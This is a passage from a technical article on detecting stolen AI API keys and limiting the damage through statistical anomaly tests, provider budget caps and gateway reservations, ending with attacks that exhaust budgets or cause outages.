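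Tracking spending by model can reveal a stolen key before much money is lost. If an application has only used a cheap model and its key suddenly calls an expensive one, the first call is suspicious however little it cost. A developer trying out a new model would trigger the same alert, but most finished applications change models rarely enough that someone can check each alert.

### Fixed amounts and percentages

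The simplest test is a fixed amount. If x is the day's spending and A is the chosen amount, the alarm condition is:

x > A

A fixed alarm works well for keys that should spend very little. One set at $20 a day would have suited the Mexican company, which normally spent $6. Fixed alarms work less well for a growing application, because someone has to keep raising the amount.

Budget alerts use a percentage of a monthly budget. If M is the spending so far this month, B is the budget and p is the chosen percentage, the condition is:

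M > p × B

Google's spending-cap budgets send alerts at 50, 80 and 100 percent. Suppose a key averages $1,000 a day and has a monthly budget of $36,000, which leaves some room for growth. With no theft, the 50 percent alert arrives on day 18 and the 80 percent alert on day 29. If a thief adds $150 a day, they arrive on days 16 and 26. Spending reaches $34,500 after 30 days, so the 100 percent alert never arrives. The only sign of theft is that the first two alerts came early, which the reader will notice only by remembering when they usually come.

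A percentage rise compares spending with the baseline, f, and raises an alarm when the increase exceeds a chosen rate, r:

(x − f) / f > r

The problem with this rule is that the same percentage is a very different amount of money in different accounts. A 40 percent rise is $2.40 a day for the Mexican company and $40,000 a day for the company with 100 keys. Detectors therefore often add a minimum dollar amount, which prevents alarms about trivial sums but doesn't make the test more sensitive for large accounts. The percentage is also undefined when the baseline is zero, as when a thief activates AI models in an account that has never used them. AWS displays "N/A" in such cases.

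### Standard deviations and seasonal forecasts

A test based on the standard deviation takes account of how variable a key's spending normally is. With μ as the average and σ as the standard deviation, it calculates:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A common rule raises an alarm when z is greater than 3. For the key that averages $1,000 a day with a standard deviation of $150, that means any day above $1,450. A steadier key with the same average and a standard deviation of $30 would trigger the alarm above $1,090.

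The rule works badly when spending follows a weekly pattern. An office application might spend $1,300 on each weekday and $250 on each weekend day. Its average is $1,000 a day and its standard deviation is about $470, even if every week is identical, so the three-sigma limit is about $2,400. If a thief adds $1,000 on a Saturday, the day's spending is five times its normal amount but still lower than an ordinary Monday's.

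A seasonal forecast solves this by comparing like with like. The forecast for a Saturday might be the average of the last eight Saturdays. The alarm condition becomes:

x > f + c × s

Here f is the forecast, s is the usual size of its error and c determines how strict the test is. More elaborate forecasts also include growth and daily patterns. Detectors often express the result as a range in which spending should fall. DoiT gives the example of a 90 percent interval, which should contain 90 percent of new values. The other 10 percent of normal values fall outside it, half of them above the range if the errors are symmetrical. A detector with no other condition would then raise an alarm for high spending on one normal day in 20.

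Forecasts need enough examples of each pattern. Sixty days of history include eight or nine Mondays but only about two month-ends, so a large monthly report may look like theft until the detector has more data.

### Running averages and cumulative sums

Except for the budget alert, all the tests above look at one period at a time. A small theft may raise spending slightly on most days for weeks without ever producing an extreme day. Bourazas explains in his lecture slides that a single-day test ignores this recent history, and that adding up the evidence from successive days can reveal a small, lasting change much sooner.

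One way to include the history is an exponentially weighted moving average, which counts recent days more heavily than old ones:

mₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)mₜ₋₁

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.2, the new average is one fifth of today's spending plus four fifths of yesterday's average. Averaging smooths out chance variation, so the standard deviation of the average settles at σ√(λ / (2 − λ)), or $50 for the $1,000 key. A limit three standard deviations above the mean is then $1,150 instead of $1,450. If a thief adds $300 a day, the expected average passes the limit on the fourth day. If the thief adds $150 a day, the expected average approaches $1,150 but never passes it, so the alarm goes off only after a few days of high legitimate spending.

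A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the amounts by which spending exceeds the baseline. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The one-sided version, which looks only for increases, is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μ) / σ − k)

The method raises an alarm when S exceeds h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and h sets how much evidence an alarm requires. Typical values are k = 0.5 and h = 5. For the $1,000 key, this means adding each day's spending minus $1,075 to the total, resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raising an alarm when it exceeds $750.

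The invented figures below show a theft of $150 a day from such a key.

| Day of theft | Spending | Above or below $1,075 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,120 | +$45 | $45 |
| 2 | $1,260 | +$185 | $230 |
| 3 | $1,010 | −$65 | $165 |
| 4 | $1,330 | +$255 | $420 |
| 5 | $1,190 | +$115 | $535 |
| 6 | $1,080 | +$5 | $540 |
| 7 | $1,040 | −$35 | $505 |
| 8 | $1,290 | +$215 | $720 |
| 9 | $1,170 | +$95 | $815: alarm |

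No day comes close to the single-day limit of $1,450, yet CUSUM raises an alarm on day 9, after the thief has taken $1,350.

### How long each test takes

Statisticians compare such tests by their average run length, which SAS, a statistical software company, defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. The average run length should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a change.

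The calculation for the three-sigma rule uses only the normal distribution. Without theft, the chance that a day's spending exceeds $1,450 is 0.00135, so a false alarm occurs once every 741 days on average. A thief who adds $150 a day raises average daily spending by one standard deviation, which leaves the limit only two standard deviations above the average. The daily chance of an alarm is then 0.0228, and the average wait is 1 / 0.0228, or about 44 days.

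CUSUM is harder to analyse because each day's total depends on the previous one. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average run length as:

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the size of the theft, in standard deviations, minus k, and b is h + 1.166. With a theft of $150 a day, Δ is 0.5, b is 6.166, and the average wait for an alarm is 10.3 days. With no theft, Δ is −0.5 and the formula gives one false alarm about every 938 days.

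| | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 741 days | 938 days |
| Average delay, theft of $150 a day | 44 days | 10.3 days |
| Average loss | $6,600 | $1,550 |
| Average delay, theft of $300 a day | 6.3 days | 3.9 days |
| Average loss | $1,900 | $1,170 |

CUSUM detects the smaller theft about four times as fast, with slightly fewer false alarms. The three-sigma rule is also unreliable for a theft of this size, which the averages don't show. It would detect half of such thefts within about 30 days, but one in ten would go undetected for more than 100 days and cost over $15,000. Quesenberry (1993), in *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables*, likewise found that a test for one point beyond three standard deviations generally had poor sensitivity on the industrial control charts he studied.

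CUSUM's advantage shrinks as the theft grows. Either test would usually detect a theft of $1,000 a day from this key in the first day's figures. Most of the thefts with published losses were far larger than the victim's normal variation, so CUSUM would have had little advantage in those cases. It is more useful against small thefts, which rarely become public.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculations assume that spending is normally distributed and independent from day to day, and that the detector uses the true mean and standard deviation. For CUSUM, they also assume that the running total is zero when the theft begins. SigmaXL, another statistical software maker, warns that users are unlikely to know the true mean and standard deviation.

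CUSUM is very sensitive to an error in the average because the error accumulates each day. An average based on ten days of spending would typically be off by about $47. If it is $47 too low, the error uses up most of the $75 daily allowance, and false alarms come about every three months instead of every two and a half years. With 60 days of history, the typical error falls to about $19, and an underestimate of that size causes a false alarm about every 11 months.

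Days of very high spending also tend to be more common than a normal distribution predicts. Suppose the key's spending has the same average and standard deviation but follows a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail of high values. The three-sigma rule then gives a false alarm about every 194 days instead of every 741. Real AI spending may be even more uneven. An agent's cost can climb steeply as its history grows, and one developer's test can use more tokens in an afternoon than the rest of the team uses in a week.

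CUSUM assumes a constant average, so growth in legitimate spending can cause a false alarm. If legitimate spending on the $1,000 key rises by $200 a month, it passes $1,075 after about 11 days and CUSUM begins to add up the excess. The total should reach $750 about 15 days later, so the alarm would go off within four weeks.

Updating the baseline prevents this, but it also gradually absorbs an ongoing theft into the baseline. If the baseline is the average of the last 60 days, a theft of $150 a day raises it by $75 after 30 days and by the full $150 after 60. From then on the stolen use looks normal. A thief can exploit this deliberately, but it also happens by accident whenever a slow theft lasts long enough.

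Better statistics can't distinguish a product launch from a theft that raises spending by the same amount. CUSUM takes about four days to raise an alarm whether the extra $300 a day comes from a permanent new feature or a thief. Someone who knows about the launch has to adjust the baseline. If a theft begins in the same week, the adjustment may hide it unless that person checks which keys and models account for the increase.

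### The detectors from AWS, Google and Microsoft

The three largest cloud companies include anomaly detection in their billing tools. Google has a standard detector and a newer, faster one for AI services.

| Detector | History used | What it compares | Timing | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | At least 10 days | The last 24 hours with the same period on earlier days | About three runs a day, on data up to 24 hours old | For automatically configured accounts, more than 40 percent and $100 above expected spending |
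| Google, standard | Past spending; no length given | A project's costs with expected costs | Next day | Chosen automatically from the customer's usage; the customer can change it |
| Google, early alerts for AI | Past spending; no length given | One service's daily cost in one project with a seasonal baseline | 20 to 40 minutes after use | Set by Google; the customer cannot change it |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days | A subscription's total for the day with a forecast | 36 hours after the day ends | Outside a preset confidence interval |

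Google's early alerts are by far the fastest. Nambi (2026) announced them as a preview on 28 July in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*. The system estimates costs before Google has finalized them and lists the three billing items that contributed most to the rise. Billing administrators get email notifications by default, according to Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies*. In the 40-minute theft from the idle Gemini prototype, an alert after 20 minutes would have arrived when the thief had spent about $3,000, and one after 40 minutes would have arrived as the theft ended.

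Until November 2025, AWS's detector compared the costs of an incomplete calendar day with the totals for full days. If a thief doubled an account's spending from midnight, the total at noon would only have equalled that of a normal day. The detector now compares rolling 24-hour periods (AWS, 2025), so the total at noon would cover 12 normal hours and 12 doubled ones, making it 50% above normal. The detector can act on this increase only when the billing data arrives.

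The detector also does not monitor products that other companies sell through Amazon's marketplace, and AWS includes Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock in that category. A thief could run Claude all day on a stolen AWS credential without triggering the detector. AWS tells customers to track these charges with its separate budget alerts. When an account starts using a service the detector does cover, the detector needs ten days of history before it can find anomalies there. If a thief is the first person to use a model service in an account, the thief's own spending becomes that history, although a monitor that watches the whole account might still detect the rise.

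The default settings can add almost another day to the delay. New customers get a daily email at the address of the account's root user. AWS prepares it at midnight UTC, so an anomaly found at 04:30 goes unreported for more than 19 hours. Customers can get immediate alerts, but they must first set up a notification channel.

Microsoft's detector is the slowest. It waits 36 hours after the end of the day to make sure the data is complete, according to Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost*. A theft that starts just after midnight therefore goes untested for about 60 hours. At the $1,700 an hour that the Mexican developers lost, that would come to about $102,000. The detector uses WaveNet, a type of neural network, to forecast the total for a subscription (a division of an Azure account), so a theft from one application can go unnoticed in the total. Customers have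 to create an alert rule to receive an email, and Azure sends only one for each anomaly.

Security products can avoid billing lag by using records other than billing data. Palo Alto Networks bases its denial-of-wallet alert on the cloud companies' audit logs. The alert learns from 30 days of activity and tests activity in ten-minute periods. The company rates the alert's basic form as low severity, so a busy security team may review it after most other alerts.

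None of the three cloud companies gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for AI spending in the documentation for these detectors. Classmethod's *What AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is good at* describes an informal test of the AWS detector, but not on AI spending. These sources therefore don't show whether Microsoft's neural network finds more thefts than a simple average would. A company can roughly test its own detector by adding an imaginary theft to several months of past spending data and counting the days until the alarm.

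### False alarms across many keys

Monitoring each key separately makes a theft easier to detect but produces more false alarms. The three-sigma rule gives one false alarm per key about every two years, so a company with 1,000 keys would get 1.35 a day, or about 490 a year. If one key is stolen each year and the rule catches the theft, only about one alarm in 500 is real. At 20 minutes each, checking every alarm would take more than 160 hours a year, and staff might stop checking carefully by the third month.

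With the lognormal spending described above, the same company would get about five false alarms a day. Testing more often also increases false alarms. An hourly test with the same error rate would produce about 32 a day across 1,000 keys, although many would come from the same busy afternoon and a good system would combine them.

The company could raise its limits until it got only about one false alarm a month. Under the three-sigma rule's assumptions, this would require a limit of four standard deviations, or $1,600 a day for the example key. A thief taking $150 a day would then go undetected for 741 days on average and take about $111,000. With CUSUM, raising h from 5 to 8.5 would produce about the same number of false alarms. The average delay in detecting this theft would grow from 10 days to 17, and the thief would take about $2,600. For a company with many keys, this difference is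 the strongest argument for using CUSUM.

Setting a minimum dollar increase also reduces false alarms. If 900 of the 1,000 keys normally cost less than $5 a day, alerting only on increases of at least $100 would remove nearly all the false alarms from those keys and still catch serious theft. It would miss the tiny requests that thieves use to test keys, so those requests need a separate check.

Companies often prioritize the remaining alarms by dollar amount. AWS's daily email, for example, lists only the ten most expensive anomalies. This is sensible for controlling costs, but a theft of $150 a day may never appear on the list at a company where legitimate projects regularly exceed their forecasts by thousands of dollars.

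## How budget caps stop spending and how much gets through

A hard cap works without anyone reading an alert or deciding whether theft caused a rise in spending. Some spending still gets past the cap, because nobody knows exactly what a request will cost until the model has finished answering, and many requests may be running at once.

### One request through a cap

The most reliable caps set money aside before a request runs. A gateway that works this way takes four steps:

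1. It estimates the most the request could cost, using the number of input tokens and the limit on output tokens.
2. It checks whether the budget can cover that amount and, if so, reserves it.
3. It forwards the request to the provider.
4. When the response ends, it replaces the reservation with the actual cost, which is called settlement.

For example, a customer-support chatbot might send 10,000 input tokens to GPT-6.2 Astra and limit the answer to 4,000 tokens. At ordinary prices, the input costs at most $0.08 and the output at most $0.16, so the gateway reserves $0.24. If 8,000 of the input tokens are cached and the answer is 1,000 tokens, the actual cost is $0.0592, and the gateway returns the remaining $0.1808 to the budget.

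The gateway admits a request if:

U + R + w ≤ B

Here B is the cap, U is the settled spending, R is the total reserved for requests still running, and w is the new request's maximum cost. The check and the reservation must be a single atomic step, so no other request can read the balance between them.

Suppose $1 remains in the budget and 100 requests arrive together, each costing $0.50. A gateway that only checks a running total admits all 100, because none of them has finished and added its cost to the total, and the customer pays $50. A gateway that reserves each request's cost before admitting it admits the first two and refuses the other 98.

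The estimate depends on the output limit. OpenAI's output limits cover reasoning tokens as well as the visible answer, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*. If a request has no limit, the gateway has to assume one. The LiteLLM gateway assumes about 16,000 tokens, according to LiteLLM's *v1.101.0rc1*. At Astra's prices, that means reserving $0.64 for the output alone. In strict mode, LiteLLM refuses any request whose maximum cost exceeds the remaining budget. Outside strict mode, it shrinks the reservation to fit and lets the request run, so the final cost can exceed the cap. Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement* describes another gateway that reserves and adjusts in the same way, which its developers call experimental and unfit for production.

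A cost estimate based on token counts can be too low, because storing text in the cache costs more than ordinary input and each web search adds a separate charge. To guarantee that spending stays within the cap, a gateway has to assume the highest possible price for every part of the request.

High estimates tie up money that most requests never use. With $1 left, the gateway in the chatbot example can run only four requests at a time, although the dollar would pay for 16 typical ones. The gateway could shorten answers instead of refusing requests. With $0.20 left, for example, it could reserve up to $0.08 for the input and spend the other $0.12 on 3,000 output tokens. The gateway also needs to release reservations left behind by a crash, or they will gradually fill up the budget.

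Anthropic's gateway for companies that share one account among many developers uses the simpler method. According to Anthropic, the gateway checks a developer's spending before each request and adds the cost after the response. If a developer who has nearly reached the cap sends a hundred requests at once, all of them could therefore get through. If a developer cancels a response partway through, the gateway still counts the text already sent, at about one token for every four characters, so developers can't evade the cap by cancelling early.

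The same gateway prices any model it does not recognize at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If such a model actually cost $8 and $40, as Claude Fable 5.2 does, a $500 cap would allow $800 of real spending.

### Estimating the overshoot

Most providers' caps rely on cost figures that arrive late, which leads to a larger overshoot. A rough formula is:

overshoot = r × d + F

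Here r is the rate of spending, d is the delay before the refusal takes effect and F is the remaining cost of requests still in progress at that point. In the theft that cost Jet Night's victim almost $1 million in eight hours or less, the thief spent about $2,080 a minute. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would have let through about $21,000. The thief sent about 17 requests a second, so if each took 30 seconds, about 520 would have been in progress when the cap took effect. At $2 each, they would have added at most about $1,000.

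| Delay | Jet Night's victim | Mexican developers | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $10,400 | $140 | $100 |
| 10 minutes | $21,000 | $290 | $200 |
| 1 hour | $125,000 | $1,700 | $1,200 |
| 12 hours | The whole $1 million | $20,600 | $14,300 |

These amounts are in addition to whatever remained in the budget when the theft began. With $10,000 left, Jet Night's victim would have reached the cap in under five minutes and lost about $31,000 in total with a ten-minute delay. When the budget is small, the delay can affect the loss more than the size of the cap does. The thief who used the idle Gemini prototype spent about $150 a minute, so a $10 cap with a ten-minute delay would have allowed a loss of about $1,500, which is far less than $6,000 but far more than the cap.

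Requests in progress can push spending further past a cap when customers submit work in bulk. A batch of 100,000 requests at three cents each would add $3,000 if the provider finished it after the cap took effect.

Rate limits restrict how fast a customer can spend. A customer limited to 150,000 tokens a minute can spend at most $6 a minute on Astra's standard output, so a ten-minute delay in enforcing the cap adds at most $60. A company that needs a firm limit can set its cap at the amount it is willing to lose minus this maximum overshoot.

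### Caps from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI's caps have changed twice in about two years. In May 2024, Willison, in *OpenAI*, welcomed a new monthly cap for projects because it let him publish a strange demo without risking bankruptcy if it became popular. According to OpenAI's settings page at the time, requests beyond the cap "will be rejected".

By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's budget limits no longer stopped requests. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer with dozens of projects described setting a $1 limit on a test project and finding that requests continued after a warning email. The customer reported that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that the limits now only sent notifications and that the documentation was wrong. Another thread, *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, complained that OpenAI had made the same change to the organization's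 limit without telling customers. In October 2025, ea016 wrote in *Tell HN* that the removal had happened "a few months ago" and that a leaked key on the highest tier could now spend $200,000 a month.

OpenAI restored hard limits on 22 July 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Customers can set a monthly limit for an organization or a project, and OpenAI has since added one for individual keys. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that enforcement is not instantaneous and that recorded spending can "slightly exceed" the limit, but gives no figure for the delay. To create an organization-wide cap, the customer has to enter an amount and also turn on the setting that enforces it. A limit set in 2024 and not reviewed since may not be a hard limit, so it is worth checking.

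Google has several overlapping caps. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly project caps on 16 March, the month after the theft from the Mexican developers. A cap takes effect about ten minutes after spending reaches it, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. At the rate of that theft, a $250 cap would have stopped the spending after about 19 minutes and $540, instead of two days and $82,314. Batches and agent sessions may also exceed the cap, according to Google's *Billing*.

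Google also limits each billing account according to its payment history. The monthly limit is $250 in Tier 1, $2,000 in Tier 2 and $20,000 to $100,000 or more in Tier 3. Accounts move up automatically. A customer who pays $180 a month qualifies for Tier 2 a few days after the first payment and for Tier 3 in the sixth month, when total payments pass $1,000. By then the limit is at least 111 times their usual monthly spending. These limits work like a credit limit, so customers who want a budget have to set their own.

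Google's third kind of cap, the spend-cap budget, is part of its general cloud billing tools and covers one service in one project. Google Cloud sends alerts at 50 and 80 percent of the budget. At 100 percent, it blocks new requests to that service but finishes those already running. Google does not say how many minutes the block may take to start, and it bills the customer for any excess. A cap on the Gemini API does not affect the same project's use of Google's Agent Platform, which also sells access to models, so the customer needs a cap on each to keep a thief whose credential works for both from switching. Customers who buy through a reseller cannot use these budgets.

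Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier, according to its *Rate limits*. Customers can set lower limits for the organization or for a workspace. Limits on the default workspace may not count some usage, including sessions of Anthropic's managed agents, but the organization's limit counts all of it. Anthropic does not say how quickly these limits take effect or who pays for spending above them. Mistral, a French model provider, also lets customers cap a workspace's monthly spending, according to its *Manage Workspace usage and limits*.

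### Building a cap on Bedrock or Azure

Customers of Amazon Bedrock usually have to build a hard cap themselves. AWS Budgets can send an alert or start an automatic action, but AWS usually updates the budget figures only every 8 to 12 hours. The theft from Jet Night's victim could have begun and ended between two updates.

*Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs*, an article on Amazon's community site AWS re:Post, explains how to turn an alert into a cap. When a team's spending reaches 100 percent of its budget, the alert starts a small program that adds a rule denying that team access to Bedrock's models. The rule overrides the team's other permissions, and another program or an employee must remove it when the budget resets. The article advises leaving a buffer because billing data is delayed. The rule applies only to that team's role, so it does not stop a thief using a different one.

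AWS re:Post's *How to enforce per-user spending limits on Amazon Bedrock* offers two designs for capping individual employees' spending. The first checks billing records every hour and costs about $3.50 a month. The guide's estimate of about an hour's delay is probably too low, since AWS says elsewhere that cost data can be up to 24 hours old. The second estimates costs from Bedrock's request logs within seconds and updates the list of blocked users every five minutes, for about $15.50 a month. It is the better choice against theft, because avoiding one hour's delay at the Mexican developers' rate would save $1,700. However, the sample code for both designs limits the list to 200 people, so once it is full, any other employee who exceeds a budget could keep spending.

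AWS is also testing a built-in spending limit with a small number of customers. When a project reaches its monthly limit, AWS pauses everything in it, including databases and servers that have nothing to do with AI. AWS notifies customers at 50, 75 and 90 percent of the limit. The lowest limit they can set is $20 or AWS's estimate of their likely spending, whichever is higher, and a high bill the previous month raises that minimum. A customer might therefore be unable to set a low limit just after a theft.

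Microsoft's Azure budgets, like Amazon's, have long sent alerts and started actions that the customer has prepared. Microsoft's billing usually lags, so a cap that relies on these actions would act too late against a fast theft. For a quicker cap, a customer can count tokens in a gateway.

### Gateway caps

Gateways can cap spending over shorter periods and for smaller groups of users. Cloudflare (2026) introduced dollar limits for its AI Gateway in June. Customers can set daily, weekly or monthly limits by model, provider, user or team, and choose a rolling period instead of one that resets on a fixed date. Cloudflare calculates the cost of each request from the model's price and adds it to the total "in real time".

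LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes caps for keys, users, teams and individual models, among others. A single key can have several at once, such as $10 a day and $100 a month. Customers can also cap each agent session.

| Control | Scope | Period | Delay | Who pays the overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hard limit | Organization, project or key | Month | Not instantaneous; no figure | Not stated, but it counts as recorded spending |
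| Google project cap | Project | Month | About 10 minutes | Customer |
| Google tier cap | Billing account | Month | No figure | Not stated |
| Google Cloud spend-cap budget | One service in one project | Month | No figure; faster than billing reports | Customer |
| Anthropic limit | Organization or workspace | Month | No figure | Not stated |
| Bedrock, budget alert and deny rule | Team | Usually a month | 8–12 hours between updates | Customer |
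| Bedrock, request logs and deny rule | User | Month | About 5 minutes | Customer |
| Azure, budget alert and customer's own program | Set by the customer | Set by the customer | 8–24 hours for cost data | Customer |
| Cloudflare gateway | Model, provider, user or team | Day, week or month | No figure; updates "in real time" | Customer |
| Anthropic gateway | Developer | Day, week or month | Until the response ends | Customer |
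| LiteLLM gateway | Key, user, team, model or agent session | Seconds to months | Little, if it reserves first | Customer |

The provider charges for every request that a gateway forwards, so a company that runs a gateway pays for any request it forwards by mistake. If a thief copies the provider's key and bypasses the gateway, only the provider's own cap limits the spending, and the standard caps at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are monthly. A company with a gateway should therefore set caps at both the gateway and the provider.

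### Fast spending and automatic top-ups

A thief can spend a month's budget in an hour or less. At the rate of Jet Night's supplier, a $36,000 budget would last 17 minutes. The 50 percent alert would arrive less than nine minutes before the budget ran out, or later if the spending figures were delayed.

Ordinary rate limits are high enough to allow this on small accounts. Anthropic's lowest standard limits for Fable 5.2 are 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute, which cost $8 a minute at full use. A customer could reach a $500 monthly cap in just over an hour on that model alone, and faster by using several models at once, because many have separate limits. Tokens read from the cache add to the cost without counting toward the rate limit. Anthropic also restricts how quickly use can grow, which would slow spending in the first few minutes.

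Prepayment limits losses, but a customer with $50 in credit can still lose more than $50. Google deducts the cost of Gemini requests from prepaid credit within minutes and stops all the account's keys when the balance reaches zero. Delays can push the balance below zero, and Google then takes the difference from the customer's next purchase.

Automatic top-up removes most of this protection. Google recommends it to avoid interruptions and gives the example of adding $100 whenever the balance falls below $30. A thief spending as fast as the one who robbed the Mexican developers would trigger about 17 of these payments an hour. Google lets customers set a monthly maximum for automatic payments, but manual payments don't count toward it. An employee who keeps adding credit to restore a failing service can therefore exceed the maximum without noticing the theft.

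### Who can change a cap

A cap protects a company only from people who cannot change it. A program can create, replace or delete an organization's hard limit with a single call, according to OpenAI's *Spend Limit*. The program needs an admin key, which is more powerful than the keys that applications use to reach models. A thief who finds an admin key on a developer's laptop can remove the limit before using the models. In 2025, the customer who reported the loss of OpenAI's project caps also edited a project limit from an account that should have had read-only access.

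Anthropic similarly lets programs control spending limits, although setting organization and workspace limits this way is still in early access, according to *Set Spend Limit*. For enterprise customers, Anthropic separates permission to read limits from permission to change them. A dashboard that displays spending needs only permission to read, so a thief who stole its key could not use it to raise a cap. Anthropic's gateway also records who changed each limit, with the old and new values. An alert for any increase or deletion would create little work, since most companies rarely change their limits.

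Anyone with the editor role on a Google project can change the project's cap in AI Studio, the website where developers manage Gemini. Google Cloud has a specific permission for configuring spend-cap budgets. However, moving a project to another billing account deletes its spend-cap budgets and lifts any cap in force. AI Studio's own project cap stays in place after the move, but its spending total resets to zero. Companies that restrict who can edit budgets should also restrict who can move projects.

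Employees can also disable a cap by accident. Suppose a Google Cloud spend cap blocks a company's application on the 10th of the month, and an employee lifts the cap, assuming it was too low. The cap then stays off until the 1st of the next month, and a thief who caused the spike in spending can continue without limit. To keep the protection, the employee has to lift the cap and then raise the budget amount, because Google does not allow changes to a budget while it is blocking requests.

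### Budget flaws in LiteLLM

Budget caps in the LiteLLM gateway have failed in many ways, including through security flaws. Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting litellm package* (2026) describes a flaw from April that let an ordinary logged-in user change a budget. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.82.4. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported a more serious problem, in which an ordinary user could combine three flaws to become an administrator and take over the server. That user could then read every provider key stored there and bypass the gateway's budgets altogether. LiteLLM had already released a full set of fixes on 2 May.

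Other failures were bugs that needed no attacker. According to LiteLLM, the task that resets budgets at the end of each period malfunctioned for some keys in version 1.84.0 and some later ones, repeatedly opening short gaps in enforcement. CodSpeed's *fix(proxy): model_max_budget silently broken for routed models* lists a fix for another bug, in which caps on particular models had no effect when the gateway routed requests under a different name, so a customer would have seen a cap in the settings that was not being enforced.

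Some gaps are deliberate. If an employee uses a team's key, LiteLLM applies the team's budget, not the employee's personal one. Version 1.94.0 enforced both, but the next release reversed the change. An employee who has used up a personal budget can therefore continue on the team's key unless the company also sets a budget for each team member. Cloudflare's gateway normally relies on the user or team name that an application sends with a request, so a caller who can change that name can charge someone else's budget. Cloudflare has been testing a version that checks the person's login instead.

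Gateways also need a rule for when they cannot read their spending records. Anthropic's gateway waits two seconds for its database and then lets the request through by default, because otherwise a database failure would stop all AI use at the customer's company. Customers can set it to refuse requests instead. LiteLLM's overall budget has no effect if the customer runs the gateway without a database, and the only sign of this is a warning at startup. Refusing requests is safer for a test project with a small budget, but a hospital's main application may need to let them through.

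LiteLLM's public record is long partly because its code is open and its developers publish their fixes, so the record does not show that other gateways are safer. Customers can test any gateway by giving a spare key a $1 budget, sending many requests at once and comparing the provider's charge with the cap. They should repeat the test after each upgrade and at the start of a new budget period.

### Using a cap to cause an outage

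The main objection to hard caps is that an attacker can easily use them to shut down a service. Suppose a public chatbot has a monthly cap of $500 and each exchange costs just under six cents. An attacker can exhaust the cap with about 8,400 exchanges, which takes about seven hours at 20 a minute. The chatbot then refuses everyone until the month ends or someone raises the cap. If the attacker repeats the attack, the company has to choose between paying again and staying offline.

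The damage can spread beyond the application under attack. When a Google billing account reaches its tier cap or runs out of prepaid credit, Gemini requests stop in every project on the account, so an attack on a forgotten prototype could take down the company's main product. AWS's new limit pauses a whole project, then permanently deletes its data if the customer does nothing for 90 days. AWS recommends the limit mainly for experiments, and for production only where a brief pause is acceptable.

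Ambiguous error messages can make the outage longer. OpenAI uses the same general error code, 429, for a spent budget and for requests that arrive too quickly. Anthropic also uses it for both when a customer reaches a tier's cap. A program that responds to every 429 by waiting and trying again will keep failing until the budget resets. Both companies include a more specific code, which the program can use to alert someone. Without that alert, staff may assume the server is busy and ignore the errors, much as METR's staff had learned to do.

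Nested caps, which set several limits for different periods and users, make this attack slower and less harmful. Suppose the chatbot normally spends $30 a day, and the company sets caps of $10 an hour, $100 a day and $1,500 a month. With only the monthly cap, an attacker spending $150 a minute would exhaust the budget in ten minutes. With all three, it would take at least 15 days, giving the company time to find and block the source. The attacker could still use up the $10 at the start of each hour, causing repeated short outages.

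Per-user caps reduce that problem. A limit of $0.50 a day allows about eight exchanges, and an attacker would need 200 accounts to use up the chatbot's daily $100. This works well where accounts are hard to obtain, as they are inside a company, but poorly on a website that requires no account or lets anyone open one with a made-up email address.

The thresholds also need to suit the account's normal spending. *Scaling AI Code Review Without Scaling Your AWS Bill* describes the limits used by FivexL, a consultancy that runs AI code review on Bedrock. FivexL blocks use that reaches 9 percent of the monthly limit in a day or 45 percent in seven days, and sends warnings at 3 and 15 percent. On a $36,000 monthly limit, the blocks would come at $3,240 in a day or $16,200 in a week. If a key normally spends $1,000 a day, a thief could double that without triggering either block, and the monthly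 cap would take effect on day 18. The weekly warning would come at $5,400, below the key's normal $7,000 a week, so staff would soon ignore it. FivexL's percentages make more sense for an account that normally uses much less than its limit.

When a budget runs out, a gateway such as Cloudflare's can switch to a cheaper model instead of refusing requests. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra, so an attack that cost $100 an hour on Astra would cost $25 on Sol if it used the same number of tokens. The fallback model needs its own cap, because $25 an hour still comes to $18,000 over 30 days.

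Even with these measures, a company has to decide how much it would pay to stay online. If an hour's outage costs a shop $5,000 in lost sales and an attack adds $100 an hour to its AI bill, the shop should keep serving customers while it looks for the attacker. The Mexican developers, by contrast, normally used $180 of AI a month, and the theft cost $1,700 an hour, so a low cap is clearly worth the risk of an outage for an account like theirs. A large business can set an emergency cap well above its normal spending, at the point where it would rather be offline than keep paying.

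## Attacks that make each request or task expensive

An attacker can exhaust a budget with few requests. Using up the public chatbot's $500 monthly cap took about 8,400 ordinary exchanges, or seven hours at 20 a minute. If each answer ran to 32,768 tokens instead of 1,000, an exchange would cost about $1.33, and 376 of them would use up the cap in 19 minutes. A monitor that counts requests would record 20 a minute in both cases. A rate limit of 150,000 tokens a minute would slow the attacker to three or four long answers a minute, but the attacker would still use up the cap in under two hours.

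Agents make request counts even less informative. A user sends one message, and the agent may call the model dozens of times before it replies. An attacker who prolongs that work raises the cost of the task, but the company's records may still show only one message.

### Prompts that produce very long answers

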